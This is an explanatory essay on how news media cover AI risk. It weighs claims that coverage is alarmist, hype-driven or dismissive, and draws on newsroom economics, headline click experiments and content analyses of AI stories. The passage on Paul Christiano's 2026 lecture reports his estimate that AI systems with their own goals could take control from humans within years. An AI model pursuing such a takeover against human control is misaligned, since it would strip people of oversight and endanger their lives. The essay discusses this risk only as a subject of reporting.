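# Alarming news coverage of AI risk, its effect on beliefs, and whether podcasts, niche communities and curated sources inform people better

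## Three complaints about AI news, and what would test them

News coverage of AI risk is journalism about the harm that artificial intelligence does or might do. It became a regular part of the news after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Online news sites began covering the subject in earnest in January and February 2023, and television stations soon ran chatbot stories almost daily, according to data from Columbia University's Tow Center in the *Columbia Journalism Review* article *How the media is covering ChatGPT*. By June 2023 the cover of *Time* read "The End of Humanity". Extinction was in the headlines again in September 2026, when a researcher at the AI company Anthropic warned of it and leading figures in the field backed the warning (Semafor, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026).

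In this debate, existential risk means the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Immediate harms are those AI causes now, such as bias, fraud, misinformation and job loss. Much of the dispute is about how much news coverage each should get.

A common claim about alarming coverage of AI risk is that news organisations favour frightening stories because they are short of money. According to this claim, repeated exposure to such stories leads the public and even experts to misjudge the danger, and people do better if they turn from broadcast news to narrowcast sources. Broadcast news here means news for a large general audience, whether from a newspaper, a television channel or a general news site. A narrowcast source, such as a specialist podcast, newsletter or forum, serves a small audience with a shared interest. A curated information diet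 is a set of sources that someone has deliberately chosen.

### Panic, hype and disbelief

Critics of AI journalism disagree about what is wrong with it. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who has followed technology coverage for two decades, objects to its panic. In *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, an essay for the online magazine Freethink, she writes that the press offers two futures, one in which AI saves everyone and one in which it kills everyone, and that the second has "far outweighed" the first. She attributes this partly to commercial incentives. For example, a *Guardian* writer reported that an article on worst cases for AI had drawn five times as many readers as one on best cases.

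Most of her essay, though, traces the warnings to two overlapping movements: the rationality community, which grew up around the web forum LessWrong, and effective altruism, which tries to direct charitable money to where it will do the most good. A few very rich donors finance both. She says reporters quote the warnings but leave out the movements and their funding. She asks journalists to "situate their warnings within the networks that produce them", not to denounce every such claim.

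That context would help a reader, but it can't establish whether a warning is true. In *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how public debate handles catastrophic risk, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) advises decision-makers to disregard attacks on the motives of people who raise an alarm, unless the attacks bear on the credibility of those people's advice. Weiss-Blatt's account also fits poorly with the common claim that niche communities inform people better, because she says the alarm started in one.

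Rasmus Nielsen, writing as director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, thinks the typical fault is hype. In his 2024 article *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, he grants, citing Weiss-Blatt, that some outlets dwell on killer robots, but he finds AI coverage as a whole "industry-led and generally positive, even uncritical". He draws on research such as the Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate*, which examined eight months of reporting in six UK outlets and found that nearly 60% of articles were prompted by an industry product, initiative or announcement. Nielsen acknowledges that most of this research predates the boom in generative AI, the systems that produce text and images, and that early work on UK headlines from after the boom may come closer to what Weiss-Blatt describes.

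Felix Simon, who studies news and AI at Oxford, takes a position between the two. He told CJR in 2023 that coverage of a new technology tends to split into predictions of apocalypse and promises of utopia before it turns to real effects. By 2024 he was milder, and said in the BBC article *'Journalists are feeding the AI hype machine'* that many reporters had "a solid grasp of this field".

Other critics treat panic and hype as one problem. During the extinction debate of September 2026, Karl Bode accused the technology industry of talking the press into "hyperbolic doomsday gibberish" (*Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, 2026). Natasha Lennard objected that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and military AI while technology executives grow rich (*Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, 2026). If Bode is right, a frightening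 story can also be industry-led, and a count that treats the two as opposites will misclassify such stories.

Shakeel Hashim's complaint is close to the reverse of Weiss-Blatt's. Hashim works at Tarbell, a nonprofit that supports AI journalism, and writes a weekly newsletter on AI called Transformer. Interviewed during the 2024 US presidential campaign by Daniel Filan, in *Shakeel Hashim on AI Journalism*, an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, he said that most journalists simply do not believe that AI able to do nearly everything a human can do is possible, let alone close. He called their scepticism justified, because technologists have promised to change the world many times before. But many reporters also take talk of such AI for marketing, and Hashim thinks they misread a sincere belief. He wants them to treat it as a hypothesis and ask what would happen to the economy, to politics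 or to catastrophic risk if it came true in two years. Filan pointed to an oddity that fits the complaint: magazines print sympathetic profiles of people who expect dangerous AI soon, yet the idea rarely reaches the political pages. (An opinion column of just the kind Filan had thought missing appeared a few days after the recording.)

Hashim has a stake in this, since he helps award grants for AI journalism and publishes a narrowcast source himself. Weiss-Blatt would also want listeners to know that the podcast receives money from the Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruism grant-maker.

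These three complaints could all be right, because they concern different parts of the coverage. Nielsen relies mostly on studies from before ChatGPT, Weiss-Blatt starts from the headlines of 2023, and Hashim is talking about what reporters leave out. All three would be right if the press printed product news most days, ran an extinction headline now and then, and didn't mention very powerful AI in its election coverage.

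Content analysis, the systematic coding of texts by people or software, can test each complaint separately. If Weiss-Blatt is right, stories about extinction should take up a large or prominent share of coverage and should seldom mention who funds the people they quote. If Nielsen is right, most sources should come from companies and the tone should be mostly favourable. Some counts of this kind exist. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026), for example, reports a cautionary bias in North American stories. Hashim's complaint is the hardest to test because it is about what stories leave out. A coder would have to read stories about jobs, elections or climate and record how many consider that very powerful AI might arrive within a few years.

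### Four links in one claim

The common claim is a chain of four statements, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

- Money favours alarm: frightening stories attract more readers or revenue than calm ones, and newsrooms under financial pressure publish more of them for that reason.
- Coverage is in fact alarming: frightening stories make up a large part of what people see about AI.
- Repetition changes beliefs: people who meet such stories often come to think differently about AI, and their views stay changed.
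- Narrowcast sources correct the result: people who use them end up with more accurate beliefs, and the sources are the cause.

Paris Martineau, a reporter at the technology publication The Information, told CJR that lost advertising revenue, smaller newsrooms and the chase for web traffic help to explain "breathless" coverage. Hashim also points to newsrooms' lack of money, but says it leaves reporters without the time to cover most of what happens in AI. An overstretched reporter might just as plausibly rewrite a company's announcement because that is quick. Financial trouble alone is therefore not enough to predict whether coverage will be panicked, absent or full of hype.

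Audiences may have differed before they chose their sources, and evidence for the last statement has to account for this selection effect. Subscribers to a technical newsletter may know more about AI than television viewers because people who already knew more subscribed. The last statement could also be true when others in the chain are false. A good newsletter might inform its readers better than a newspaper does even if the newspaper's coverage is too optimistic rather than too alarming.

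### How repetition could change a belief

Media researchers distinguish several ways news can affect an audience. Framing means emphasizing some aspects of a subject over others. For example, a reporter can accurately cover the release of a new AI model as a business story, a science story or a safety story. Agenda setting is the effect that the amount of coverage has on which issues people consider important. Even neutral articles about AI could move it up a voter's list of concerns if there were enough of them.

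Cultivation is the hypothesis that long exposure to the same picture of the world in the media leads people to believe it. The availability heuristic is the habit of judging a risk by how easily examples come to mind.

Agenda setting, the availability heuristic and cultivation should affect people differently. Under agenda setting, a person may come to rank AI among the country's main problems and still think extinction is as unlikely as before. The availability heuristic should raise the person's estimate of the danger itself, perhaps after a single vivid story. Cultivation should show up only over years, as a gap between heavy and light users of the same media, so a researcher who questions people ten minutes after showing them one article will learn little about it.

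A further difficulty is that no AI takeover has ever happened, so the examples that come to mind are likely to be from films. Benj Edwards, a reporter at the technology site Ars Technica, told Weiss-Blatt that everyone has grown up with science fiction about AI taking over the world. A researcher who finds that keen followers of the news are afraid of AI would still need to rule out films such as *The Terminator* as the source of that fear.

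None of these mechanisms implies error, either. Heavy coverage of a real danger might leave people closer to the truth than they were.

### Measuring understanding when the risk is in dispute

To say that coverage distorts beliefs about a risk, one needs a reliable estimate of that risk to compare them with. Investigators can often make at least a rough estimate for immediate harms, for example by counting fraud cases or testing a hiring system for bias. For existential risk, there is no agreed figure. Price observes that prominent people disagree about it, and that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested even for more familiar machines. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in 1986. NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the rate at about 1 in 100. Before the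 accident, a newspaper reader could have cited people inside NASA in support of either number.

Price's main argument is that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. As a very crude upper limit for a technology that might endanger the species, he suggests the record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights. If a researcher gives a 10% chance of catastrophe and is too high by a factor of a thousand, the true figure is 1 in 10,000, still a thousand times Price's limit. A member of the public could therefore be badly wrong about the probability and still be right that the matter deserves urgent attention. But Price's principle is not a way to estimate the probability, so it cannot show that frightened people have estimated it well.

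Accounts of AI can also err by understating its power. Joshua Rothman of the *New Yorker*, a guest on WNYC's *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* in September 2026, discussed how accounts that maximise AI's power and rival accounts that minimise it both risk misunderstanding the technology.

Researchers cannot check beliefs about existential risk against the truth, so they have to use indirect measures. The simplest is knowledge of checkable facts, such as what a named system did in a published test or what a law requires. A quiz can measure this cheaply, with little dispute about the answers. But the choice of questions affects who scores well, since a quiz about failed safety tests will favor different readers than a quiz about medical uses. People can also know all the facts tested and still draw a poor conclusion about the danger.

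Forecasts that can be scored later come closer to measuring judgement. People give probabilities for events with a deadline, and researchers compare these with what happens. But the questions that resolve soon are rarely the ones in dispute. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI takeover in the coming year at 10%, another puts it at 1%, and no takeover happens. The first gave that outcome a 90% chance and the second gave it 99%, so the year's evidence favours the second by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. If a takeover did happen, there might be nobody left to score the forecasts. Researchers must therefore assume that skill on short-term, ordinary questions carries over to a very different kind of question.

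Readers can check immediately whether coverage agrees with the range of expert opinion, including on existential risk. They need to compare it with the whole range, because they can find some expert to support almost any view. But experts can share the same mistakes, especially if they read the same things. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has written that the forum's ideas heavily influenced leaders at four or more of the five biggest AI developers. Hashim would judge journalists by their distance from researchers in the field, while Weiss-Blatt would first ask which movement those researchers belong to.

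Expert opinion also changes. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. Semafor reported that by September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. A member of the public who had agreed with Christiano at the start of the year and heard nothing since would no longer agree with him, even though their own beliefs had stayed the same.

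### One warning, several reports

Christiano's next public warning shows why alarm and inaccuracy need separate measures. He opened the Hinton Lectures, which the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton hosts in Toronto, on 9 November 2026, the date on the AI Safety Foundation's page for *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*. He founded the Alignment Research Center, which works on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Before that, at OpenAI, he developed the technique of training models on people's ratings of the models' answers. He has been on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation since September.

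The journalist Paul Wells (2026) quotes Christiano's lecture at length in *Driverless*, an issue of his newsletter. Christiano saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He defined takeover as a situation in which AI systems with their own goals are in control, and a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as someone trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. He put the odds of takeover in that time at "something like a coin flip" if developers carried on as fast as they could.

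*Forbes Australia* reported this as an alarm bell. Shivaune Field's article, *'Sock puppets'* (2026), uses the word "chilling" more than once and leaves out both the coin flip and the definition of takeover. But it quotes the central warning correctly, so a reader would learn that a leading researcher holds this view. The article also calls the lectures inaugural, though this was their second year, and describes Christiano only as formerly of OpenAI, without mentioning his seat on the board. The headline of Alice Gibbs's *Newsweek* article, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (2026), is more frightening, but it stays close to what Christiano told the audience about most of the people in the room. The article gives the wrong day for the lecture.

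*OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year* (Joe Wilkins, Futurism, 2026) got the substance wrong. It opens by giving even odds of a takeover "over the next year or so", whereas Wells gives three years. The headline is better supported, because the article also quotes Christiano as giving "maybe 20 percent" for death, enslavement or serious disruption within a year. The article is dismissive as well as alarming, calling the lecture bizarre and Christiano's position self-defeating, so a coder who recorded only its tone might not know how to classify it.

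Wells also made a mistake. He put the line "AI will probably kill most of us" above the most careful quotations in any of these reports, but Christiano doesn't say that in the quoted passages. The most likely single cause of a person's death can still have a probability well under one half.

A week later, the technology site The Next Web published a calmer report, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026). It gives the number, the conditions and Christiano's insistence that he spoke as a private citizen. Its headline is still slightly firmer than Christiano was, since he said the risk looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Calm or cheerful reports can also mislead, as when a journalist repeats a company's claims about its product without checking them, which is Nielsen's complaint.

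Reporting a speaker's views faithfully is only one kind of accuracy. Someone who read only Field would know what Christiano thinks and could answer a quiz about it. But they would have heard from two scientists who share a view and from nobody who disputes it, so they might misjudge how much expert opinion varies. They also would not learn whether Christiano is right.

Constantin's source was a specialist podcast episode with an alarming title. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, gave Christiano 99 minutes to explain his views. In the episode's full title, Patel warns that AI capable of toppling the government could be a year away. The warning reflects Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance of such systems within a year if nobody slows down. Patel includes that condition in the episode summary but not in the title.

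## Whether a shrinking news business rewards alarm

Timothy B. Lee, a technology journalist who trained as a computer scientist, has made the economic case against his own trade. In a 2024 essay that Nieman Lab republished, he argued that shallow or sensational technology stories cost less to produce than careful ones and often attract more readers. Spelled out in full, the argument runs like this:

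1. Advertising money and traffic from search engines and social media fall.
2. Publishers cut reporters to save money.
3. The remaining reporters write more stories and have less time for each.
4. Publishers judge a story by the attention it gets, usually in clicks or page views.
5. Dramatic stories get more attention for the same work, so newsrooms publish more of them, including frightening ones about AI.

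There is good evidence that news traffic and newsroom jobs are falling, but much weaker evidence that frightening headlines benefit publishers. In the best-known set of headline trials, fearful words were associated with fewer clicks.

### Falling traffic and smaller newsrooms

Google search sent publishers a third fewer visitors in November 2025 than a year earlier, and 38% fewer in the United States, according to the Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026). The figures come from the analytics company Chartbeat, which tracks more than 2,500 websites. They may slightly overstate the trend because the US held a presidential election in November 2024. Facebook sent 43% fewer visitors than in May 2023, according to Charlotte Tobitt's *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025* (2026) in the trade publication Press Gazette.

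Small sites have lost the most search traffic. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) puts the two-year fall at 60% for sites with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day and 22% for large publishers. These numbers also come from Chartbeat, so they are not independent confirmation. Similarweb, another analytics company, estimated a smaller fall of 15% in worldwide search traffic in the year to July 2025, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Traffic Apocalypse* (2025).

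Many publishers blame their loss of readers on the AI-written summaries that Google now places above its search results. The Reuters Institute is less sure how much of the loss the summaries explain. Google has largely kept them out of searches about hard news, and sites that depend on weather, TV listings or horoscopes are more likely to have suffered. A company that loses readers for those pages may still cut technology reporters, but that loss is not an obvious reason to make its AI stories more frightening.

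Tobitt's *Journalism job cuts in 2026 tracked* (2026), a running list of redundancies, gives financial details for some companies. Forbes told staff in September 2026 that it was cutting jobs because of revenue shortfalls in the first half of its financial year. *Our Dogs*, a British weekly that had covered dog shows since 1895, closed after a year in which it lost £390,000 on revenue of £1.1 million. Channel 4's revenue has held roughly steady since 2019, but it is cutting 340 jobs because its operating costs have risen by a quarter.

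Tobitt counted at least 3,444 job cuts in UK and US journalism in 2025, 11% fewer than in 2024 (*More than 3,000 journalism job cuts tracked in UK and US*, 2026). The true number is probably much higher, since the count relies mainly on announcements by larger companies. Other tallies differ on whether cuts rose or fell. FTVLive's *17,000 Jobs Slashed* (2025) cites a count by the firm Challenger of 2,254 news jobs lost up to November, half the previous year's number. RBR's *Shrinking Newsrooms Push Journalists Deeper Into AI Adoption* (2026) gives an 18% rise, apparently for a broader set of media jobs. Slower cuts would not mean that newsrooms are growing again, because each year's losses add to earlier ones.

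The cuts continued in 2026. According to the Pew Research Center, the *Washington Post* cut a third of its workforce in February, and its executive editor, Matt Murray, cited a steep decline in online traffic among the reasons. The BBC plans to cut about 2,000 jobs, but it is funded mainly by a licence fee, so its troubles give it little reason to seek more clicks.

The evidence that each reporter now writes more stories is weaker. The media company Cision surveyed 1,899 journalists in early 2026, and 49% named a lack of resources, including staff cuts and growing workloads, as a leading challenge, up from 29%, RBR reports. But some large publishers have begun to doubt the value of publishing more stories. Reach, the UK's biggest commercial publisher, told staff in September that it would put less emphasis on the number of stories and, by the end of the year, replace page views with readers'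 active time as its main measure. USA Today Co told its staff that growing an audience by producing more content "isn't as effective as it once was". If these companies act on this, their reporters may get more time per story. But they may have as much reason to dramatise as before, since a dramatic story may hold readers as well as attract them.

### How many reporters cover AI

Shakeel Hashim has estimated that only about 20 journalists worldwide cover AI full-time and roughly 100 part-time. His estimate appears in *The Case for Journalism on AI*, an early 2025 post by one of his colleagues at Tarbell, and excludes the reporters Tarbell places in newsrooms. The post does not name the journalists counted or define "full-time". Nobody appears to have published a newer count, and the number may well have grown, because the post describes AI as one of the few subjects on which newsrooms were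 trying to expand.

Hashim similarly told Filan that there was more AI reporting than he would have expected a couple of years earlier, and that national papers such as the *New York Times* had hired for it. Newsrooms were still slow to respond, because an AI desk takes time to build and the subject moves fast. He also said that most of the coverage was in technology publications, and some of those have since lost staff. In October 2026 the publisher Future made cuts at TechRadar, Tom's Guide and Android Central, which it blamed on falling search traffic. Android Central reportedly lost its whole editorial team.

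Even if the true number of specialists were five times Hashim's estimate, people who mainly cover other subjects would still have to write much of the world's AI news. A general reporter with an hour to spare can't easily test a company's claim about its new model or a scientist's warning.

### Alarm or press release

Thin newsrooms could therefore produce hype instead of panic, and there is no shortage of people to supply them with announcements. Everything-PR (2026), a site for the public relations trade, puts the ratio at six public relations workers for every journalist. (The site has an interest in the subject, and its figures combine several sources.)

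Marisa Porto, a professor of journalism at the University of North Carolina, said in Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening* that newsrooms report each new model or product but seldom return to ask whether it worked, whether anyone adopted it or what it cost. She blamed the speed of the industry, a system that favors whatever is new, and the lack of money for slower work. In the same article, Felix Simon said reporters tend to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny.

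Lee thinks the same incentives produce both flattery and scandal, depending on the subject. A reporter who pitches a young company as the next big thing has a reason to exaggerate its importance and, once the work has begun, to avoid hard questions, because a disappointing answer might kill the story. *Forbes*, *Fortune* and *Inc.* all put Elizabeth Holmes on their covers before the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that the blood-testing technology of her company, Theranos, did not work. Once a company is a giant, a flattering profile is no longer news, and reporters write about it mostly when it does something wrong. If Lee is right, coverage of AI companies should have become harsher as they grew, regardless of whether the risks changed.

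Lee's clearest example of fear concerns self-driving cars. In December 2023 the robotaxi company Waymo reported that its cars had driven more than 7 million miles without a human driver and had 75% fewer crashes with injuries than people driving on the same roads. Lee and another reporter agreed that hardly anyone would read about it, and Lee's article got little attention. But news outlets widely report crashes involving self-driving cars, even when the car is not at fault. Lee also criticises a *Washington Post* report that fatal crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot had "surged". The article left out how many miles people had driven with Autopilot on, so readers could not tell whether the rate of fatal crashes had risen.

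Lee's opening example is harder to classify as alarm or hype. In November 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI staff had written to the company's board about a discovery that "they said could threaten humanity", a system called Q* that could solve grade-school mathematics problems. The article was frightening but also made the company's technology sound momentous. Lee complains that Reuters did not mention research on mathematical problems that OpenAI had published that May, so readers had no way to judge the claim. The article would have been no more informative even if the staff had been right to worry.

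Charlie Warzel of *The Atlantic* told Straight Arrow News that some of the most prominent people in AI have themselves said publicly that their product would put most people out of a job. This connects the two predictions, because a newsroom that repeats what its sources say will publish cheerful stories when they launch a product and frightening ones when they issue a warning.

The timing and emphasis of alarming stories could help show why newsrooms run them. If newsrooms mostly repeat what others say, the stories should cluster in the days after a company or a well-known researcher says something alarming. If they choose alarm because it sells, they should also run frightening stories in weeks without such statements, and lead with the frightening part when the news is mixed.

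### What lost advertising did to French newspapers

The strongest evidence on how newspapers respond to a loss of advertising comes from France, where the government announced in 1967 that it would allow advertising on television. National newspapers had much more to lose than local ones because they relied on brand advertising, while local papers carried classified advertisements and notices from nearby shops. Angelucci and Cagé (2017), in *Newspapers in Times of Low Advertising Revenues*, followed both groups from 1960 to 1974, using the local papers as a comparison group. This difference-in-differences design removes whatever affected all newspapers alike and leaves the effect of competition from television advertising, provided that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

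Compared with local papers, national papers lost 24% of their advertising revenue and employed 21% fewer journalists. The space they gave to news did not shrink, so each journalist had to fill about 27% more of it (1/0.79 ≈ 1.27). This roughly matches the common argument that each reporter has to write more stories. Subscription prices fell by 11%, and there were signs that readers became less educated and less well-off.

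Angelucci and Cagé did not measure tone, so their study cannot show whether the papers became more alarming. In their economic model, a newspaper hires journalists partly because good reporting attracts readers, and advertisers pay to reach those readers. When advertisers pay less for each reader, the newspaper spends less on attracting them. Falling advertising revenue by itself should therefore make a newspaper try less hard to get attention, which complicates the usual account that a shrinking news business rewards alarm. For alarm to increase, it has to attract readers more cheaply than reporting does. Lee believes that it does, and headline trials are one way to check.

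### What made Upworthy's readers click

Upworthy, a website founded in 2012, became famous for its clickbait and at its peak reached more people than the *New York Times*. Its editors often had to think of 25 headlines for one story. They picked the most promising, and the site showed each visitor one of these at random and counted the clicks. Since the story was the same, the test isolated the effect of the headline (and sometimes of the picture beside it).

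Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed 22,743 of these trials from January 2013 to April 2015. They covered about 105,000 headline versions, which the site showed more than 370 million times and which drew about 5.7 million clicks. The team had to settle its hypotheses and methods on a smaller sample before it received the main data, so it could not hunt for a striking result afterwards. It then dropped trials that did not vary the headline and merged duplicates. The main finding is based on the remaining 12,448 trials, with 53,699 headlines.

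A program counted words from standard lists. The negative list has 744 entries, such as "wrong" and "bad", and the program reversed the count after a "not". The statistical model gave every story its own baseline, since some stories are simply more interesting than others, and adjusted for the length and difficulty of the headline and for how long Upworthy had been running. In a simplified form:

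log-odds of a click = story's baseline + *b* × share of negative words + *c* × share of positive words + adjustments

The estimate for *b* was 0.015, meaning that an increase of one standard deviation (the typical variation between headlines) in the share of negative words raised the odds of a click by 1.5%. For a headline of average length, about 15 words, one more negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and one more positive word lowered it by 1.0%. The result held with other word lists and other ways of handling negation. The effect of negative words was strongest in stories on government and the economy.

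The common claim is about fear, though, and negative words also include sad, angry and critical ones. Robertson and colleagues predicted that fear, anger and sadness would all increase clicks, but only sadness did.

| Change in the headline | Effect |
|---|---|
| One more negative word | click rate up 2.3% |
| One more positive word | click rate down 1.0% |
| More sadness (one standard deviation) | odds of a click up 0.7% |
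| More fear (one standard deviation) | odds of a click down 0.7% |
| More joy (one standard deviation) | odds of a click down 0.9% |
| More anger (one standard deviation) | no clear effect |

This does not prove that adding a frightening word to a neutral headline loses readers. The analysis left out headlines without emotional words, and it scored fear as the share of a headline's emotional words that expressed fear. The word lists are also rough, since their fear scores had a correlation of only 0.29 with the judgements of people who read the headlines, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A headline about AI killing everyone would probably score as both negative and fearful, and the two findings imply opposite effects on readership.

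Robertson and colleagues suggest that fear may matter more for sharing than for reading. People click in private but share in front of others, and earlier research had linked fear and anger to sharing. If so, a frightening AI headline could be shared widely on social media without being the one most people open.

A 2025 follow-up on the same archive, *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, also looked at group identity. Across 43,932 headlines, negative language alone raised the click rate by 4.3%, words that name a social group raised it by 5.9%, and the two together raised it by 9.9%. Negative language about a group the reader did not belong to raised clicks by 14.1%, against 1.6% for the reader's own group. These results suggest that a story setting readers against technology billionaires would get more clicks than one about a danger to all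 of humanity, in which everyone belongs to the threatened group, but the trials did not test either kind of story.

Matias (2024), one of the researchers who published the archive, reported that visitors had probably not seen headlines at random between June 2013 and January 2014. The likely cause was a cache, which stores copies of pages to cope with heavy traffic and seems to have served everybody one version for a while before switching to another. According to a formal correction whose signatories include Aubin Le Quere and Ebersole, the problem affected up to 7,004 tests, or 22% of the archive. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without these tests and got nearly identical results.

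A more serious doubt is whether Upworthy's readers resemble those of other sites. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* combines more than 150,000 headline field experiments with five further experiments on 8,369 people. In its tests across 398 news platforms around the world, negative headlines had no advantage on average. The effects varied widely and depended on what readers wanted from the news. Because these tests cover so many more platforms, they are a better guide to the news business as a whole than results from one site that specialised in clickbait.

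### Whether the gain could steer an editor

Even if the Upworthy result applied everywhere, the gain would be small. Across the full set of trials, a million showings of a headline brought about 15,400 clicks, and one more negative word would add about 350. (At the filtered trials' average click rate of 1.39%, it would add about 320 to 13,900.) If, for illustration, a site earned two cents of advertising per click, the extra word would add $7 to $308 in revenue.

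An editor could not have seen such an effect in a single test, either. The average headline in the filtered trials drew about 52 clicks. One negative word would add about one click, while chance typically moves such a count by about seven. An editor would have to pool thousands of tests, as Robertson and colleagues did, to notice the effect. But if a site always kept the winner of each test, and negative versions won slightly more often, its headlines could still become more negative without anyone intending it.

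Editors also had stronger ways to attract clicks than negative words. In one trial of four headlines for a story about cannabis, the best had a click rate of 0.94% and the worst 0.58%. Over a million showings, that would be a difference of 3,600 clicks, ten times the effect of a negative word, though part of the gap is surely luck. The best headline teased readers with drug slang. Longer headlines also did better, and an increase of one standard deviation in length had more than twice the effect of negativity. Matias summarises another team's comparison of 24,333 pairs of Upworthy headlines, in which words such as "I", "she" and "they" also attracted readers.

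Upworthy was one of the most test-driven publishers in the world, but the pull of negativity did not stop its editors from presenting the site as a source of positive news. Their headlines used slightly more positive words (2.83%) than negative ones (2.62%).

The trials have a larger limitation when applied to AI news, because they compare headlines for the same story, while the common claim is mainly about which stories newsrooms choose. The *Guardian*'s articles on the worst and best cases for AI had a fivefold gap in readers, which suggests that the choice of story could matter far more than a word in the headline. But this is only one pair of articles, and they differed in more than mood. Robertson and colleagues also didn't examine AI stories separately. Their topics included entertainment, parenting, and government and the economy, but not technology. And they counted clicks, which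 are worth different amounts to different publishers.

### What subscriptions change

A publisher funded by advertising earns something from every visit, while one funded by subscriptions needs readers to decide each month that the whole product is worth paying for. In the Reuters Institute's survey of 280 news executives, 76% named subscriptions and membership as a revenue focus, and 68% named display advertising. Far more of them wanted to increase original investigation than reduce it, and most of those with a view on general news wanted less of it. The executives were describing intentions for their own companies, but these plans don't seem to rely on dramatic coverage.

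*Engagement vs. Commitment* (2026) is the most direct test of whether polarising articles reduce a publisher's subscriptions. Such articles kept readers on the site for longer but made them less likely to subscribe. A simple comparison had suggested the opposite, because people who choose these articles are more likely to subscribe anyway. The negative effect appeared only once the analysis accounted for this.

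The estimated fall in subscriptions is more than two and a half times the average weekly subscription rate of 0.63%. The average reader's rate can't fall that far, since it can't go below zero, so the estimate describes a particular group of readers whose choice of articles could be shifted during a heated political period. The direction of the result is therefore more useful than its size. Polarising stories also differ from frightening ones, since supporters of rival parties can be equally worried by the same warning about AI.

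Polarising articles increased time on site, the measure that Reach is adopting. A publisher that tracks reading time instead of page views but still sells mainly advertising would therefore still have a reason to publish them. Social media and news aggregators also favour whatever holds attention, which adds to the pressure even on publishers that would rather have subscribers.

Subscriptions also have drawbacks. Paramveer Dhillon of the University of Michigan and colleagues followed 17 regional US newspapers that introduced paywalls, and found that local news coverage fell by 5.1% on average. They interpret this as a shift towards subjects with wider appeal. AI might be one of those subjects, since it interests people in every town, but they do not report whether coverage of it increased.

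Paywalls also reduce readership. Streyczek (2025), in *Political Effects of Newspaper Paywalls*, estimates that they cut newspapers' page views by 25 to 30%. In the US counties most exposed to paywalls, people became 1.6 to 2.4% less likely to answer factual questions about party affiliation correctly. If subscriptions do produce calmer and better reporting, fewer people see it. Lee makes the same point about technology news, where a year of The Information costs $399. He doubts that ordinary readers would reward better reporting even if it were free, because most of them can't tell which reporting is better.

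Alarming articles can also be popular with a subscription newspaper's readers. Ian Hogarth's *Financial Times* article on the "race to god-like AI" was among the newspaper's most-read of the year, according to *The Case for Journalism on AI*. It also reportedly helped create the political will for a British government taskforce on AI.

### Whether headlines darkened as revenue fell

American news headlines became more negative between 2000 and 2019. David Rozado, Ruth Hughes and Jamin Halberstadt (2022), in *Longitudinal analysis of sentiment and emotion in news media headlines*, used language models to label the sentiment and emotion of 23 million headlines published by 47 outlets in that period. They found that a growing share of headlines expressed anger, fear, disgust or sadness, while emotionally neutral headlines became less common.

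The news business shrank over the same years. Angelucci and Cagé report that US newspapers' advertising revenue fell from nearly $50 billion in 2000 to less than $20 billion by 2017, and that the average number of journalists per paper fell from 39 in 2001 to 23.5 in 2015. But two trends coinciding for twenty years is weak evidence that one caused the other. Social media also grew in this period, and American politics became more hostile. Right-leaning outlets were more negative than left-leaning ones throughout, which falling revenue does not obviously explain.

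Fearful headlines got fewer clicks at Upworthy, so the theory that editors simply follow clicks does not easily explain the rise in fear. Editors may instead have been responding to shares, events or each other. A convincing test would resemble the French one. It would check whether headlines became more negative at outlets that lost a lot of advertising than at similar outlets that lost little.

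The collapse in search traffic to publishers cannot have caused the first headlines about extinction from AI, which appeared in the spring of 2023. Tobitt reports that search traffic fell by a third in the year to November 2025 but was still only 21% below its level of May 2023, so it must have been higher in late 2024 than when those headlines appeared. Job cuts fit the timing better, since 2023 was the worst of the three full years in Tobitt's tally, with about 6,000 jobs lost in the UK and US. But hundreds of millions of people also first heard of ChatGPT that year, and newsrooms with plenty of money would have covered that too.

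## What counts of AI coverage have found

Most counts of AI news have found more favourable stories than unfavourable ones, and few stories about extinction. But the share that researchers class as negative ranges from 5% to 40%, and they disagree about whether the coverage is fearful or optimistic. Much of the disagreement comes from which publications they chose and how they scored the stories.

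### How a content analysis works

A content analysis usually begins with a search of a news archive. The researcher chooses publications, dates and search terms, then removes irrelevant results. For *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman filtered out stories about Air India. In *An Alien in the Newsroom*, Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024) discarded headlines about Shakespeare because they had searched for Google's chatbot Bard.

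For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) found 178,172 suitable links in six countries but could retrieve only 31,252 articles. The rest had disappeared or were behind paywalls and sign-up pages. Their results therefore describe mostly free news, and subscription newspapers may cover AI differently.

The researcher must also decide whether to score headlines or whole articles. Headlines are quick to process and are all that many people see, but they can be more dramatic than the articles.

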